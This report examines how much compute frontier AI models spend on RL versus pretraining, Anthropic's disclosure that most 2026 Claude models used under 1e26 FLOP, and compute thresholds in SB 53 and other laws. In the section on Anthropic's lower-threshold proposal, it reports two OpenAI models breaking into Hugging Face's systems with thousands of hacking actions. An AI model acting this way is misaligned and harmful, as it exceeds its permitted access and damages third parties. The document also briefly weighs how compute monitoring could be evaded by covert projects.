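Equal losses are good evidence that models share a base or have very similar ones. For o1 and o3, they also fit SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built both on GPT-4o. But they aren't proof, because two bases trained on different text can have the same average loss and still differ in what they know. Loss and ability can also be only loosely connected. In a deliberately silly example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

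The loss also doesn't measure the difference in RL compute between two models built on the same base. Better fine-tuning data, better training problems and algorithms, and longer answers can all raise the score without changing the loss.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the share of each gain that came from RL compute. The index rises 6.5 points from o1 to o3, which had ten times the RL compute if the usual reading of OpenAI's chart is right. If RL compute caused the whole rise, then at the same rate the 7.6-point rise from Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet would imply a 15-fold increase in RL compute. But if RL compute caused only half of o3's gain and all of Claude's, the increase would be about 220-fold, and the loss data don't help to choose between the two estimates.

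Ivanov tested how much open models improve when loss stays fixed. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, and measured the losses of their base models on text newer than their training data. He corrected for differences in tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date:

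ECI score ≈ a + b × loss + c × release date

The yearly gain at a fixed loss, c, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at fixed loss was 52% as large (35 to 75%). The result changed little whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture.

About half of recent progress in open models therefore seems to come from something pretraining loss doesn't capture. This is a useful independent check on Kaplan's examples, which cover only a handful of models from two companies. But that half includes everything developers do after pretraining, not only RL. Many open developers also distill from stronger models, in which case some of the gain comes from RL that another company ran. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models.

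The timing of progress at the closed developers is similarly ambiguous. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. It notes that heavier RL, the obvious explanation, came within a few months of more inference compute and written-out reasoning. An index it built from one benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL hasn't focused on.

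Comparing companies gives some evidence about the cause. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's ECI scores also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may have started large-scale RL for reasoning later, which would explain two separate accelerations better than a single industry-wide cause would. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help its researchers, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

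### Pretraining has become more informative again

The newer part of OpenAI's own chart provides the strongest evidence against attributing everything to RL. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the chart's losses for OpenAI's models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss.

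The multiple is uncertain because few models came after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Either way, the change is large. At the old pace, loss would have taken almost seven years to fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761.

Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. One critique is that the test contained only code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov found that the type of text made little difference, which counts against this critique, though only for open models. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data.

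Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. Pretraining estimates were therefore least informative for the models in between, including o1 and o3. They are more informative for OpenAI's models since early 2026, whose bases differ substantially from the older ones. Pachocki also links a loss of about 0.76 to the point at which a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, so RL is probably not the only cause of those results.

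Anthropic's acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but it had kept falling before then, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The published points suggest that much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration depends on unreleased models. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and at a rate of 0.017 a year from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5 in September. From Mythos Preview to Anthropic's best internal model, which had a loss of 0.225 in November, the rate was 0.043 a year.

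Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break to match OpenAI's. If equal falls in loss brought equal gains, the scores should have jumped. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added 50 points even without any further progress in RL. The actual gain was 27 points over 19 months, or about 17 a year, which is slower than the 24 a year from GPT-4o to o3, when the loss hardly changed. The rate is uncertain because it comes from one pair of models, and the index's uneven scale may explain part of the shortfall.

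Three METR researchers proposed another explanation on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving at this can raise benchmark scores while loss stays nearly the same. If so, OpenAI's gains up to o3 would have come mainly from longer, more useful reasoning, and some of the gains in 2026 from better pretraining, leaving the overall trend fairly smooth. This is a hypothesis in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports, but it fits the table well.

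The sharp fall in loss may also be partly a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. As evidence, gw cites a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, brought together two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then used its existing computing capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. The fall should slow once that backlog is gone.

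Even for the newest models, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more pretraining compute, because better data and algorithms can also reduce loss. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models stayed below 1e26 FLOP while loss fell. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, but Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of OpenAI's improvement came from more compute.

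## Checking the estimates against reported totals and legal thresholds

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Outsiders can check their estimates against this figure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish conceded that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

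### What the total implies for RL

The figure limits RL compute only if it includes RL. The LessWrong user backslashN reports that it does, linking to a reply from McCandlish's account on X. A remark by Kaplan might suggest otherwise. In 机器之心's paraphrase, Kaplan lists RL next to experiments and synthetic data as work that still needs huge amounts of compute, whatever a single training run takes. But Kaplan was probably describing the company's needs as a whole, and a direct answer about the figure is better evidence than a paraphrase of a broader remark. If the answer is right, then for most of the 2026 models:

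RL compute < 1e26 − pretraining compute

How much this rules out depends on pretraining, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

| Pretraining compute, if it was | RL compute was below | Highest possible ratio of RL to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 9e25 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP | 11% |
| 7e25 FLOP | 3e25 FLOP | 43% |
| 5e25 FLOP | 5e25 FLOP | 100% |
| 2e25 FLOP | 8e25 FLOP | 400% |

The limit on spending is even looser. At $2 per H100-hour, pretraining in the second row would cost about $130 million at 30% utilization, and RL would cost up to $170 million at 10% utilization or up to $450 million at R1-Zero's 3.7%. Anthropic could therefore have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on RL, as Amodei forecast companies soon would, without pushing these models past 1e26 FLOP.

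McCandlish gave no figure for any single model, and "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, perhaps 800 billion of them active. At that size, pretraining on 21 trillion tokens would use the whole 1e26. Xiaomi used 30 trillion tokens for a much smaller model, so if the guess is roughly right, Mythos is probably an exception.

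Several Claude models may also share one base, and it is unclear whether Anthropic counts all of that base's pretraining in each model's total or only the training added later. Distillation is a bigger problem because, as Nesov suggests, Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos, whose compute Anthropic would presumably count separately.

McCandlish also did not mention numeric precision, which affects how much chip time a given FLOP total requires. At 30% utilization, 1e26 FLOP takes 93 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic and 46 million in 8-bit.

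### How earlier estimates for Claude compare

Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used 3e26 FLOP for the initial pretraining of the Opus 4 models, in 8-bit arithmetic. That is three times McCandlish's limit before any RL. The guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3e26 FLOP

After reading the statement, Nesov revised the estimate to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and 7.3e25 FLOP. Halving the tokens per parameter cut the estimated compute in half. The smaller model cut it in half again, because compute grows with the square of model size when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed.

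Nesov had estimated the model size partly from the presumed profit margins on Anthropic's service. The same cost per token could come from a large model on well-used chips or a smaller one on poorly used chips. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic achieved 60 to 70% of its chips' possible performance when serving customers, but now thinks 40% is more likely. The revision also replaces 8-bit training with 16-bit and 50,000 H100s with 25,000. At 40% utilization, both the old and new versions come to about 12 weeks of training, so the revised hardware assumptions are consistent with the new total.

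That agreement doesn't independently support the new figures, since Nesov chose them to fit under the limit. The old guess may still be right for some Opus 4 models, because McCandlish named none of them. If the revised pretraining figure is right, RL used less than 2.7e25 FLOP, or less than 37% of pretraining compute.

A second estimate can start from Amodei's remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $4 per H100-hour and 30% utilization, $40 million buys 1.1e25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. At $2 per hour and 50% utilization, $80 million buys 1.4e26 FLOP in 8-bit. The geometric mean of the two is about 4e25. If Anthropic's training compute had grown fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI gave for the largest training runs, it would have reached 6.4e26 FLOP two years later, in mid-2026. Most of Anthropic's models used less than a sixth of that.

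The trend failed as a guide because it depended on companies using additional chips for larger single runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had become the main source of growth in capabilities. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in one run, even if it set no limit on the pace of its own research. Compute could still be the most important resource for that research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* separately tracks the company-wide use of compute.

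### Applying one company's RL compute to another

The best guess reached earlier for Grok 4's RL was 6e25 FLOP. Most of the 2026 Claude models could have used that much only if their pretraining took less than 4e25 FLOP. With Nesov's revised pretraining figure, the total would be 1.3e26, which is over the 1e26 limit. An outsider could therefore have overestimated Anthropic's RL compute by assuming that its stronger models, a year later, used at least as much as Grok 4.

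Borrowing a ratio instead of an amount avoids this contradiction but leaves a wide range. If RL took 2% as much compute as pretraining, which is the top of the range for Xiaomi's larger model, a total below 1e26 FLOP puts RL below 2e24. At Beam's estimated 28%, the limit is 2.2e25, eleven times as high. McCandlish's statement is compatible with both ratios. It is also compatible with the best guess for o3's RL compute, 2e24 FLOP, and with amounts ten times larger or smaller than that.

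Inferring OpenAI's or xAI's compute from Anthropic's is no safer than the reverse. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than other developers but acknowledges having no access to their data. If he is right, an upper limit on Claude's compute would be too low for comparable models elsewhere. The belief is also good publicity for Anthropic, which has just gone public, whether or not it is correct.

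### What it means for monitoring compute

Some proposals for international agreements on AI depend on inspectors watching every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. The commenter backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for these proposals. One of them, Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that anyone with enough chips to exploit them would be watched. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumes, clusters too small to be watched could soon be large enough to train a dangerous model. Another commenter drew the more limited conclusion that covert projects would be easier, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

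Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP and Anthropic's improvements since then have cut the requirement to a third. A developer with all those improvements would still need 1e26 FLOP. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that takes about 32,000 H100s for three months, which would be hard to hide. A further tenfold improvement would reduce the number to 3,200. So the disclosure weakens Plan A mainly by showing how fast the compute requirement may be falling.

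### What the laws count

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) uses the same threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 1e26 "integer or floating-point operations". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the definition in full. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition doesn't distinguish operations by precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

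Whether it matters that RL counts depends on how close pretraining comes to the line. If RL takes r times as much compute as pretraining, counting it changes a model's status only when

threshold ÷ (1 + r) < pretraining compute ≤ threshold

If RL adds 5% to pretraining compute, it pushes a model over the 1e26 FLOP line only if pretraining used between 9.5e25 and 1e26 FLOP. The lower end of that range drops to 7.8e25 at Beam's 28% and to 5e25 at 100%. None of the models estimated so far clearly falls in the range. Grok 4 is far above the line with or without RL, and o3 is below it even at the top of its interval. The Claude models of 2026 are the most likely to be close.

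SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, experiments or abandoned runs. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7e25 FLOP, adds 2e25 of RL, and uses another 1.5e25 to generate training text with a different model. The total under SB 53 is 9e25, assuming that generating text isn't a "material modification". Including the synthetic data would raise it to 1.05e26, which is above the 1e26 threshold.

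SB 53 is also hard to apply when a company starts from another developer's base model. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to meet the technical definition. If a company downloads a base that took 9e25 FLOP and adds 2e25 of RL, the resulting model is over the threshold. But the company supplied only 2e25 of that compute, so on a literal reading, a company in Cursor's position could build a frontier model without being a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates.

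New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 1e26, according to 机器之心. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI notes that the Act counts synthetic data generation toward this total, whereas President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. A company that reports the same model under EU and California law may therefore have to give two different totals.

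### Anthropic's proposal for a lower threshold

McCandlish argued that a threshold of 1e26 misses some highly capable models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 1e25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other companies because its efficiency keeps its compute totals low, and he considers this effect reasonable. Anthropic has some credibility on this point because it is asking for rules that would cover more of its own models.

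McCandlish also blamed the threshold for a gap in the law's coverage. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A California State Assembly analysis quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions in five days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold could be the severity of the harm rather than the models' training compute, so the state's statement doesn't confirm McCandlish's explanation.

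A limit of 1e25 FLOP would cover o3 (an estimated 4e25 in total) and Llama 3.1 405B (about the same), but not DeepSeek-R1 (3.3e24), Beam (about 4e24) or MiMo-V2.6-Pro (just under 8e24). If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, they would offset a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two years.

### Whether to keep compute thresholds at all

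Some critics want more than a lower compute threshold. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most planned laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. Epoch AI made a similar case in a joint article with policy writers from Google DeepMind. Adding pretraining and RL compute into one total treats every FLOP alike, although some contribute far more to a model's abilities. From GPT-4o to o1 at its highest reasoning setting, accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning when answering, which training compute totals don't include.

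Distillation also makes a compute total misleading, because the rules Epoch AI examined typically count only the student model's training run. Its example is DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Similarly, giving a trained model software to search the web or run code can greatly improve its results without adding to the total.

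Regulators could account for improvements in pretraining algorithms by updating the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough when the training methods themselves keep changing, because nobody knows how much each use of compute adds or how the uses interact.

Yet Epoch AI doesn't recommend abandoning compute thresholds. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and every company's compute is measured in the same unit. A threshold only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not predict what they can do. Epoch AI also expected frontier capabilities to keep appearing in the models that used the most compute. McCandlish's statement weakens that last argument. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP, and some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier a year later used less than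 a fifth as much.

A threshold on total compute, including RL, is also harder to evade than a limit on pretraining or on loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that developers under such a limit would switch to smaller base models with much heavier RL, and might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. A regulator who counts every stage would still count the compute in both cases.

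McCandlish wants regulation to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. California may be moving in that direction. Recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) counts which companies SB 53 should cover among the choices the state still has to make.

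The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update SB 53's definitions. The law requires it to consider how simple they are to apply, whether developers can know before training that they will be covered, and whether anyone else can verify it. RL complicates all three. If scores are still rising, a developer can extend an RL run until total compute exceeds the threshold, and outsiders checking the total would have to estimate batch sizes, answer lengths and utilization.
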